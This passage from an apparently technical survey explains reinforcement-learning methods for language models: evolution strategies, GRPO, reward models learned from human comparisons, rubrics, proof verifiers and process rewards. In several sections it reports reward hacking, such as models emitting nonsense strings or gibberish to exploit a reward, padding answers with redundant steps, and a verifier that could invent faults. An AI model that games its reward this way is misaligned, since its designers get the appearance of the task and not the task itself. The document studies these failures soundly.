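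The figure of 30 copies can't serve as an estimate of D, because it depends partly on how coarse the reward is. Cho and Han note in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* that a population of one is enough when the reward is a graded measure of how probable the model makes the right answer, whereas right-or-wrong rewards often need about 30. They attribute most of the gap to the design and normalisation of the reward. When two copies can only be scored right or wrong, they often tie, and a tie doesn't show which noise was better.

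### Averaging over a neighbourhood

Evolution strategies may also not follow the slope at the model's current position, because each update raises the average score of many noisy copies of the model. This average can be smooth even where the score itself is jagged. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of scores, the update approaches the ordinary slope as models grow if the noise on each parameter shrinks faster than 1/√d, where d is the number of parameters. For 3 billion parameters, 1/√d is about 0.00002, and Qiu and colleagues used noise about 50 times as large. The theorem describes a limit, so it sets no exact threshold for a particular model, but the comparison suggests that Qiu and colleagues' updates are better described as following the average score than the ordinary slope.

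Qiu and colleagues use this idea to explain their results on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its designers wanted. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions concisely, rewarding brevity but not correctness. Models trained with GRPO sometimes drifted into producing short strings of nonsense symbols. A large enough penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting values, prevented this. The runs with evolution strategies had no such penalty, and none produced nonsense.

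| Method | Average reward for brevity | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, penalty set high enough to prevent hacking (best result) | 0.911 | 1.59 |
| Evolution strategies, larger noise | 0.919 | 0.81 |
| Evolution strategies, smaller noise | 0.889 | 0.27 |

Their explanation is that a hack has to keep scoring well when noise is added to the parameters. If nonsense earns a high score only at one precise setting, most of the noisy copies around that setting will score badly, and their average won't move the parameters toward it. GRPO samples one token at a time and can happen upon a single rewarding symbol, which it then reinforces.

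This would protect a model only against fragile hacks. If a reward favours nonsense or flattery across a whole neighbourhood of models, evolution strategies would learn to produce it just as surely. The experiment also covers only one model and one very crude reward, with four runs per setting, which is too little to support the paper's broader claim that the method is inherently less prone to reward hacking.

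### A replication, and what the model forgets

Abdi and colleagues compared evolution strategies with GRPO on four tasks, using two small models. They used Qiu and colleagues' code for evolution strategies but a different GRPO setup. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by three or four points.

The one unusually large gap is on Countdown with Llama-3.2-1B, where evolution strategies reached 15.2% and GRPO 37.6%. In the same setting, Qiu and colleagues had reported 16.8% for evolution strategies and at most 14.9% for GRPO, so the two groups disagree mainly about how well GRPO performs. On the other model that the later study trained on Countdown, both methods scored much higher than Qiu and colleagues had reported, so the protocols must differ in other ways too. It seems safe to conclude that evolution strategies can fine-tune these models, but it is much less clear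 whether they beat well-tuned reinforcement learning.

More worryingly, evolution strategies weakened performance on a task the model wasn't being trained on. Abdi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday common sense. Under GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed level. Under evolution strategies, it kept falling after the Countdown score had stopped rising, and ended about 10% below its peak. After 500 rounds, evolution strategies had moved the parameters roughly a thousand times as far from their starting point as GRPO had.

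The irrelevant units in the opening example would lead us to expect this. With the settings Qiu and colleagues used for Countdown, chance alone should move a typical parameter by about 0.00009 per round (the step size of 0.0005 divided by √30). Over 500 rounds, these random steps add up to about 0.002, twice the standard deviation of the noise. Under GRPO, about 95% of the parameters ended up within 0.000001 of their starting values. Drift in directions that are flat for Countdown can still harm performance on other tasks, such as those that require common sense.

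Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) report an apparently opposite result in *Beyond the Best Guess*. They trained models of up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and counted regressions, problems that the original model solved but the trained model did not. On three benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model had 24 regressions after evolution strategies and 106 after reinforcement learning. It also solved 84 new problems after evolution strategies, compared with 52 after reinforcement learning. Several of the authors also worked on the original paper by Qiu and colleagues.

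The two findings are compatible because Hayes and colleagues looked for declines in mathematics after training on mathematics, while Abdi and colleagues looked for declines on an unrelated test. Abdi and colleagues acknowledge that using only one such test and one training task is a limitation. A fair test would involve training the larger models and then evaluating them on many unrelated abilities.

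Hayes and colleagues mainly compare the methods when a model gets several attempts at each problem. With one attempt, reinforcement learning often did at least as well. With two or more, models trained with evolution strategies were usually more likely to produce at least one correct answer, and the gap grew with the number of attempts. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on a few kinds of answer. On more than a quarter of its regressions, the model trained by reinforcement learning gave nearly the same wrong answer every time. With enough attempts, some untrained models overtook their counterparts trained by reinforcement learning, but none overtook a model trained with evolution strategies.

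### Broadcasting an error vector

Broadcasting a short list of numbers, one for each output, is an intermediate option between broadcasting one number to the whole network and sending a separate number to each unit.

Suppose a network sorts pictures into three classes and assigns them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 when the second class is correct. With the usual classification loss, the error vector e is the list of probabilities minus the right answer, (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), so the first output should go down and the second should go up. It is harder to tell whether a hidden unit should become more or less active, because that depends on which outputs it feeds, possibly through many layers.

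Clark, Abbott and Chung (2021), in *Credit Assignment Through Broadcasting a Global Error Vector*, avoid backpropagation's backward pass by restricting the network. Each unit has one activity value per class, and each connection beyond the first layer multiplies all of these values by the same strength, which cannot be negative. The first value in any unit can therefore only push the first output upwards, the second value only the second output, and so on. If the receiving unit is active, the connection changes by

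Δw = −η(a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + a₃e₃)

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the sending unit's values and η is the learning rate. In the example above, a connection from a unit with values (1, 0, 0) changes by −0.7η, and a connection from a unit with values (0, 1, 0) changes by +0.8η. Both receive the same vector, and they correctly move in opposite directions.

Clark and colleagues prove that the true slope equals this expression multiplied by a positive factor that differs between receiving units. Leaving out the factor changes the size of an update but never its sign. The method uses no random perturbation, so it has no noise to average away. For a ten-class task, the broadcast contains ten numbers however large the network is. They report that the method matched backpropagation, but only within this unusual class of networks.

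Uzun, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Score Broadcast and Decorrelation*, work with ordinary networks and start from the fact that a perfect classifier's errors average zero for any given input. Its errors are therefore uncorrelated with anything computed from the input, including the activity of every hidden unit. If a hidden unit's activity correlates with the errors, the network has not yet used all the information available.

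Each unit keeps a running average of the product of its activity and each component of the broadcast error, and uses these averages to weight the next error vector. Suppose a unit's averages for the three classes are (0.3, −0.2, 0). When the vector (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) arrives, the unit computes 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.37 and adjusts its incoming connections to lower its activity. A unit with the opposite averages gets −0.37 and raises its activity. This is a three-factor rule in which M is a vector, a possibility neuroscientists have also raised for dopamine.

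With ten classes, though, the broadcast error contains just ten numbers, so it can correct only a limited number of correlations in a wide layer. Uzun and colleagues therefore lengthen this vector by adding copies of the error multiplied by functions of the network's predictions. On two image-classification benchmarks, their method did better than earlier broadcast methods, and the longer vector improved it further, but they don't claim that it beats backpropagation.

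Both methods are for supervised learning, where the error vector is computed from the known correct output. With only a reward, the correct output is unknown. The output units could still compute a comparable vector by multiplying r − b by the difference between the action taken and the probabilities assigned to each action. Williams's rule uses this same difference at the output layer. The hidden layers would then not need to add their own noise, but the chosen action would still be random.

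## How reward models are learned from judgements

Every method described so far takes the reward as given, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly described good scrambling would often reward behaviour nobody wanted. Yet most people could watch two attempts and say which was better.

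Deep reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, so it is impractical for people to rate everything the agent does. Christiano and colleagues instead asked people about less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, fitted a function to their answers and used that function to rate the rest.

### Turning comparisons into scores

The procedure starts with two samples of behaviour, A and B, such as two video clips or two answers to the same question. A person picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, gives the samples scores r_A and r_B. The *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the scores into a prediction:

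P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the same function that gave Williams's unit its firing probability.

| Score difference r_A − r_B | Predicted chance that a person picks A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one will beat the other.

Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made more probable. Suppose the score difference is 1, so the network predicts A with 73% probability. If the person picks A, training pushes the difference up in proportion to 0.27, the gap between the prediction and certainty. If the person picks B, training pushes it down in proportion to 0.73. When 73 people in 100 pick A, the pushes cancel (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73) and the difference stays at 1.

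People also sometimes press the wrong button. If A's predicted reward is 10 higher than B's and someone picks B by mistake, the plain model gives that choice a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so training makes a large correction. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of responses were random, which keeps the predicted probability of either choice from falling below 5%.

The model also makes the stronger assumption that one scale of scores can explain all the comparisons. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, each score difference is 1, so A scores 2 points above C and 88% should prefer A to C. Real judgements don't have to fit this pattern. People might compare A and B on accuracy but A and C on style, in which case no set of scores would fit all three results.

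### What comparisons leave undetermined

Comparisons identify only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun note in their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Adding 5 to both scores leaves r_A − r_B unchanged, so we can learn from comparisons whether one answer is better than another, but not whether either is good.

With language models, people usually compare two answers to the same prompt, so the reward model could add a different constant to its scores for each prompt and fit the data equally well. If a poem scores 3 and a proof written for another prompt scores 1, we can't conclude that the poem is better. Designers usually fix the zero point by convention. Christiano and colleagues normalized the rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation.

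An arbitrary constant does little harm if training subtracts a baseline for each prompt, as GRPO does. It would matter in a task that the agent can shorten or prolong, like the maze with a bonus at every step. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing variable-length episodes, though they did so because the end of an episode can reveal what the task is.

Comparisons also don't measure strength of preference directly. Someone who finds A slightly better every time gives the same data as someone who finds it much better every time. The score difference measures how reliably people choose A, which may be a poor guide to how much the choice matters. A trivial but obvious spelling mistake could produce a larger difference than a serious error that half the judges miss.

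### Training the policy on the score

The last step is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward model's score as the reward, except that designers usually subtract a penalty:

R = r − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the current policy gives to answer y, π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence.

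For example, suppose training makes every token in a 100-token answer 22% more probable. The logarithm is then about 20, and with β = 0.05 the penalty is 1 point, which cancels the advantage of an answer that people would choose 73% of the time.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from always giving the same kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. An earlier experiment suggests that the second reason matters a lot. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) prints samples from a model trained for positive sentiment without the penalty, and they are gibberish such as "easily easily easily!" A bonus for varied output did not prevent this.

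### From backflips to chatbots

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. People compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per pair. With 700 comparisons, the agents performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on all the robotics tasks. The Atari games were harder, though with 5,500 comparisons agents still improved substantially on most of them. An agent trained on human judgements never got past the first level of Qbert. On Enduro, a driving game, agents trained on human judgements did better than those trained with a standard algorithm on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. Each result with human judges comes from a single run, so small differences between methods mean little.

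In one demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task that had no reward function, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time. Each comparison conveys at most one bit of information, so OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* puts the total at 900 bits. For 5,000 Atari comparisons, the researchers estimated that labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, comparable to the roughly $25 cost of computing.

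Some of their design choices remain common. They asked for comparisons because people gave these more consistently than numerical ratings, and they kept collecting them during training so that the reward model was trained on the policy's latest behaviour. They also trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most, though on some tasks this did worse than choosing clips at random. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added expert demonstrations. In seven of nine games, its agents beat a baseline that only imitated the experts.

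Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons. Their reward model was a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this reward to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Part of the improvement came from the trained models writing longer summaries. After correcting for length, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter version about 65% of the time.

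The researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons. Two researchers would agree about that often if each independently picked the better summary 84% of the time. A reward model fitted to such data can't predict every choice, however large the model is.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same steps to general requests. Forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked model outputs, and a ranking of four answers supplies six comparisons. The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts. The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model, because InstructGPT had also learned from the example answers. People who had supplied no training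 data had similar preferences, but Ouyang and colleagues say they fitted the model to a specific group of people, not to human values in general.

This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. A language model can make the comparisons in place of people, which is cheaper but passes that model's biases on to the reward.

### Written rubrics

A single preference doesn't show what was wrong with the losing answer, and reward models can learn to score answers by their length or formatting. Many developers now write down what a good answer should contain. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a *rubric* as a structured set of explicit criteria, which in its most detailed form is a list of yes-or-no questions.

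In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, using a reference answer as a guide. A second language model then graded the policy's answers against these criteria. In the simplest version, the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the weight of all the criteria. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, an answer that misses only the important one earns 2.2/2.9 = 0.76.

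Having the grader read the whole rubric and give one overall mark worked better than this weighted sum. In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues compared graders that worked this way with graders that had no rubric. The scores are from HealthBench, a test of medical conversations.

| | Grader without a rubric | Grader with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% | 35.9% |

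The left-hand column shows results when the grader saw the reference answer itself, and the right-hand column shows results when it used a rubric written from that answer. A rubric alone helped about as much as a reference answer alone, and rubrics written by people did no better (34.8%) than those a language model wrote from a reference answer.

These results may overstate the method's benefit, because HealthBench itself uses rubrics, and in the main experiments the same language model supplied the training rewards and graded the test. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that depends much less on a grader, training with rubrics beat training with a grader's rating alone by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

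### Reward models that reason before scoring

Engineers can also train a grader to write out its reasons before giving a mark. In mathematics, rewarding correct final answers doesn't ensure sound reasoning, and a problem that asks for a proof may have no final answer to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a language model as a verifier. It reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor gaps or 0 for a fatally flawed one.

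Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs on this scale, and the verifier was trained by reinforcement learning to match their scores. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the mathematician's. Unlike comparisons, these scores fix a zero point, because a score of 1 is supposed to mean a complete proof whatever the problem.

A verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invented the faults it reported. Shao and colleagues trained a second model, a "meta-verifier", to check whether the reported faults were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Because the meta-verifier also helped set the training reward, its ratings aren't an independent check.

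The verifier then served as the reward model for a proof writer, which also had to assess its own proof. The reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a mark for the self-assessment, so honesty raised the reward, but a good proof raised it much more. A writer that produces a worthless proof gets 0 if it calls the proof perfect and 0.24 if it correctly explains why the proof fails.

Later, the system produced its own labels by running the verifier many times on each proof and having the meta-verifier check the reported faults. This replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Mathematicians graded the finished system's competition proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results also relied on a large search,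 with 64 initial proofs per problem and 64 checks of each, so they show that the verifier is useful but not how much it contributed as a training reward.

### How well tests of reward models predict results

Researchers can test a reward model by giving it answers of known quality and checking whether it scores the right one highest. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Most prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing would score 25%. The best model in mid-2025 averaged 84.1%, but scored only 66.3% on judging whether answers obeyed precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter.

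One area, called Ties, tests reward models on questions with several correct answers. If the question is to name a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally and both well above any wrong answer. A reward model that scored "red" much higher than the other colours would train a policy to say "red" every time.

The benchmark predicts reward models' performance much better in some uses than in others. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers from a fixed language model. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. They then used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Very weak reward models gave worse policies, but among reasonable ones, scoring 68.5 rather than 49.8 on the benchmark made little difference.

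A mismatch between the reward model and the policy mattered more. The policy often improved little when the reward model was built from a different language model or had been trained on different prompts, even if the reward model had a high benchmark score. One plausible explanation is that choosing among 16 answers doesn't change the policy, whereas training changes the answers that the reward model has to judge. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

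### What counts as a learned reward model

Several other methods use similar ingredients.

| Method | What it learns from | What rates a new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | Comparisons or scores | A fitted function |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations of the task | A fitted function |
| Verifiable reward | Nothing | A fixed check, such as a test suite |
| Direct preference optimisation | Comparisons | No separate function |

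*Inverse reinforcement learning* also infers a hidden reward function, but from how people act rather than what they prefer, as *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) explains. It therefore requires someone who can do the task, and few people could control a one-legged robot well enough to make it do a backflip.

A value estimate predicts rewards instead of supplying them, but it can start as a copy of a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues trained such a copy to predict, partway through a summary, the reward that the finished summary would earn.

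*Direct preference optimisation*, which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, does without a separate reward model by using the limitation of comparisons described earlier. With a KL penalty, the best possible policy satisfies

r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + c

where c is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so c cancels. Engineers can therefore put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the policy directly to predict people's choices. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained this way averaged 60.3 on nine tasks, and PPO with any reasonable, well-matched reward model did about as well.

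A language model that grades by a fixed rubric is harder to classify. It may not have been fitted to judgements about the task, and anyone can read and edit the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues treat a verifiable reward as the special case of a rubric with one criterion. But a rubric produces a score only after a grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion. A program can check that an answer avoids the letter "u", but a model's judgement of whether the answer clearly explains a risk depends on what the model learned in training, and another grader may disagree. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore compares candidate graders with the majority vote of a panel.

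*Autorubric* (2026) describes such rewards as interpretable but "not deterministically verifiable". In its small training run, the average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 and then declined, and a check with a different grader was inconclusive. A rubric applied by a language model is best counted as a learned reward model, except where a program can check the criteria, because the model's training determines how it applies the criteria that the rubric's author chose.

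### One number for a whole answer

Most of these reward models give one number per answer. Stiennon and colleagues' model scores only complete summaries. Twenty yes-or-no criteria have more than a million possible combinations of results, but the rubric reward reduces the results to a single score. A verifier may explain which line of a proof fails, but only its score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the proof enters the reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that human feedback, AI feedback and verifiable rewards all reduce to a single number.

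Training with a learned reward therefore often applies one global signal to every step of an answer. Both Gunjal and colleagues and Shao and colleagues trained with GRPO, which in its usual form applies the same number to every token in an answer. If a proof has nineteen sound lines and one bad one, all twenty get the same signal, and even backpropagation can't identify which line caused the low score.

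Reward models can also score individual steps. Process reward models do this for the steps of a solution, and Christiano and colleagues' original model gave a reward at every time step. Their judges compared whole clips, and the Bradley–Terry formula used the sum of the rewards in each clip. The judges didn't mark which moment of a backflip had made one clip better, so the network had to learn that from hundreds of comparisons.

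## Credit over time: outcome rewards and step-by-step rewards

A language model may write tens of thousands of tokens before its answer is checked. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero on mathematics, programming and logic problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer for most of the run and 65,536 after that. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the response had the required format, so it did not show which of the model's token choices had mattered.

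Backpropagation doesn't solve this problem. It calculates how each parameter affected the probability of each token, but not how each token affected the result.

### Moving credit backwards

An eligibility trace gives most of the credit to the latest steps. This works better when the outcome depends on recent actions, as when a baby reaches for a bottle, than when it depends on an early step, such as a mistake in the second line of a proof. If the trace shrinks by 1% per token, a token written 1,000 tokens before the end keeps about 0.004% of its credit.

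A critic can do better, because its value estimate changes at the step where the prospects change. Suppose the estimate for a chess player starts at 0.5, rises to 0.7 after a good opening, and falls to 0.2 when the player loses the queen and goes on to lose the game. With γ = 1 and a reward of 1 for winning, the prediction error δ is +0.2 for the opening, −0.5 for losing the queen, and −0.2 for the rest of the game. These errors add up to −0.5, the reward (0) minus the first estimate (0.5), because the estimates in between cancel, so the critic has divided Williams's single number, r − b, among the steps.

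The critic first has to learn those estimates, and they spread backwards slowly. Suppose a task always passes through states A, B and C and then gives a reward of 1. With α = 0.5 and all estimates starting at 0, the first trial raises only V(C), to 0.5. The second trial raises V(B) to 0.25, but V(A) stays at 0 until the third trial, which raises it to 0.125. A language model almost never writes the same long text twice, so its critic also has to generalise from one text to another.

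A critic for a language model is usually a second large network. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, GRPO, which has no critic, was designed to simplify training and use fewer resources than PPO. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative blog post, says critics have performed worse than GRPO-style methods on language models, but gives no figures.

### Rewards for progress

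Designers can also add rewards for intermediate steps, a practice known as *shaping*, but this can lead to unintended behavior. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop, repeatedly collecting the reward for progress.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer chooses any function Φ(s) (phi), called the *potential*, that rates how promising each state is. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

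F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole attempt, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to every later potential except the last. If the potential is zero wherever the task ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). The total is the same for a task that never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, because discounting shrinks the last term to zero. The agent's actions don't affect the starting state, so the extra reward changes every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy remains the best.

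Suppose a goal is five steps away and gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. One agent goes straight to the goal. Another moves back and forth forever between five and four steps away.

| Policy | Return from the goal reward alone | With +1 for each step closer | With a potential of minus the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.66 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Back and forth forever | 0 | 5.26 | 5.00 |

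The simple bonus makes going back and forth the better policy, because the agent earns 1 for each step closer and loses nothing for each step away. The potential-based reward adds 5 to both returns.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward can make the wrong policy optimal in some environment. A designer who knows the environment may still be able to use one without causing this problem. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler step rewards, which don't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

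Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, adding rewards based on a potential Φ has the same effect on learning as starting the value estimates at Φ. If Φ equals the value function V, the shaped reward is r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the reward prediction error.

### GRPO: one number for every token

GRPO uses neither a critic nor step rewards. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

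A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 2 of 8 answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each right answer gets a score of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's score.

| Right answers out of 8 | Number for each right answer | Number for each wrong answer |
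|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

Comparing several answers still gives some information about individual steps. Suppose four of the eight answers, including both right ones, begin with the same substitution, and the other four begin by expanding the brackets. The substitution gets a total of 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 = +2.31, and expanding the brackets gets −2.31. Training therefore makes the better opening more likely, although nobody marked that step. But the answers soon diverge, and after that a correct line in a wrong answer gets −0.58, like every other line in that answer.

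The top and bottom rows of the table show another weakness. As Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, learning stalls when every answer in a group earns the same reward. GRPO therefore can't learn from a problem that the model never solves.

Despite this, the method worked well for R1-Zero, which wrote 16 answers per question. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

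### At most one bit per attempt

A pass-or-fail result carries one bit of information if passing and failing are equally likely, and less otherwise. If the model passes 25% of the time, each result carries 0.81 bits on average. At a 1% pass rate, it carries 0.08 bits, and at 0% it carries none.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) uses this to set an upper bound on how much a model can learn from each attempt. Each update is the advantage (the number A above) multiplied by the derivative of the log-probability of the answer. The learner can calculate the derivative without seeing the reward, so the update can't contain more information about which answers are right than the advantage does. By this count, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. Supervised training, in contrast, gets information from every token.

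The lab tested a consequence of the argument with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. In one experiment, 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each supplied at most 320,000 bits, one per attempt. The smallest version of LoRA added about 3 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model. By the argument, that should have been more than enough, and it did perform as well as training all the weights. This result fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because a few parameters could also be enough if few directions in parameter space affect the task, whatever the reward.

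The limit applies to policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and GRPO. Thinking Machines Lab notes that an algorithm that was also trained to predict its observations might learn far more from each attempt.

How much the limit matters depends on what the model already knows. If it must learn an arbitrary number between 1 and 1,000, one example that states the number is enough to give it the full answer, but if it only finds out whether each guess is right, it needs about 500 guesses on average. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a personal blog post, reports 60 training runs on a task of this kind. Training with pass/fail rewards took far more episodes, as the theory predicts.

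A pretrained model often only needs to choose among strategies it can already use, and ten bits are enough to pick one out of 1,024. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that pretraining supplies far more bits than rewards do, but most of them have little to do with any particular task, while every bit of a reward concerns the task. The post acknowledges that learning from rewards works only when the model starts close to the skill, since learning a language from scratch this way would take far too many bits.

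An experiment in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) comes closest to a direct test. The lab trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then used the result as a teacher that scored every token written by a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 updates, while reinforcement learning had needed 70. Both runs started from the same model and reached the same level, so the low bit rate of reinforcement learning slowed learning but did not prevent it.

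The comparison makes the token scores look better than they should, though, because the teacher existed only after reinforcement learning had found a good strategy, and copying a strategy takes less work than finding one.

### Process reward models

Process reward models get more information from each attempt by scoring the steps of the solution.

Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers for school mathematics problems. Both produced similar numbers of correct answers, but models trained with feedback on steps made fewer reasoning errors. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) had people label individual steps in solutions to harder problems. A reward model trained on these labels was better at picking a correct solution from many candidates than one trained on final answers. But they didn't use it to train the model that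 wrote the solutions, and later results from Malik and colleagues suggest that how well a reward model chooses answers is a poor predictor of how well it works in training.

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in its work on R1 and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects developed, lists the recorded reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and their correctness is hard to judge. DeepSeek also considered reward hacking inevitable when a learned model scores the steps, and repeatedly retraining that model would have complicated the project.

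*DeepSeek-R1* also rejects learned outcome models for reasoning tasks, again because of reward hacking in long training runs. DeepSeek used learned rewards for general requests, where no fixed check exists. In the last stage of training, it added preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that models trained with process rewards produced nonsense or added unnecessary steps.

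The way many process reward models get their labels helps explain the unnecessary steps. A program takes a partial solution, has a language model finish it many times, and records how often the final answer is right. If 80% of the attempts succeed, the latest step gets a score of 0.8. This score estimates the value of the whole solution so far, so using it as the reward for each step encourages padding. Ten redundant lines that leave the estimate at 0.8 would add 8 to the total reward. If the reward for each step were instead the *change* in the estimate, the redundant lines would add nothing, and a mistake that lowered the estimate from 0.8 to 0.2 would get −0.6. Rewarding the change in this way is potential-based shaping with γ = 1.

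*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* uses two methods, Clip and Delta, to keep the total reward within bounds and stop the model from exploiting the scorer. With these changes, process rewards improved training, but the experiments covered only models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

Researchers have kept developing process rewards. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists methods that generate their own step labels or learn without any. One of them, Posterior-GRPO, rewards good reasoning about a programming task only if the program works, so the model can't earn the process reward for reasoning that sounds good but produces broken code. The number of new methods is weak evidence that step scores beat a well-tuned outcome reward. Shao and colleagues' proof writer, one of the more impressive systems of 2025, did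 not use step scores.

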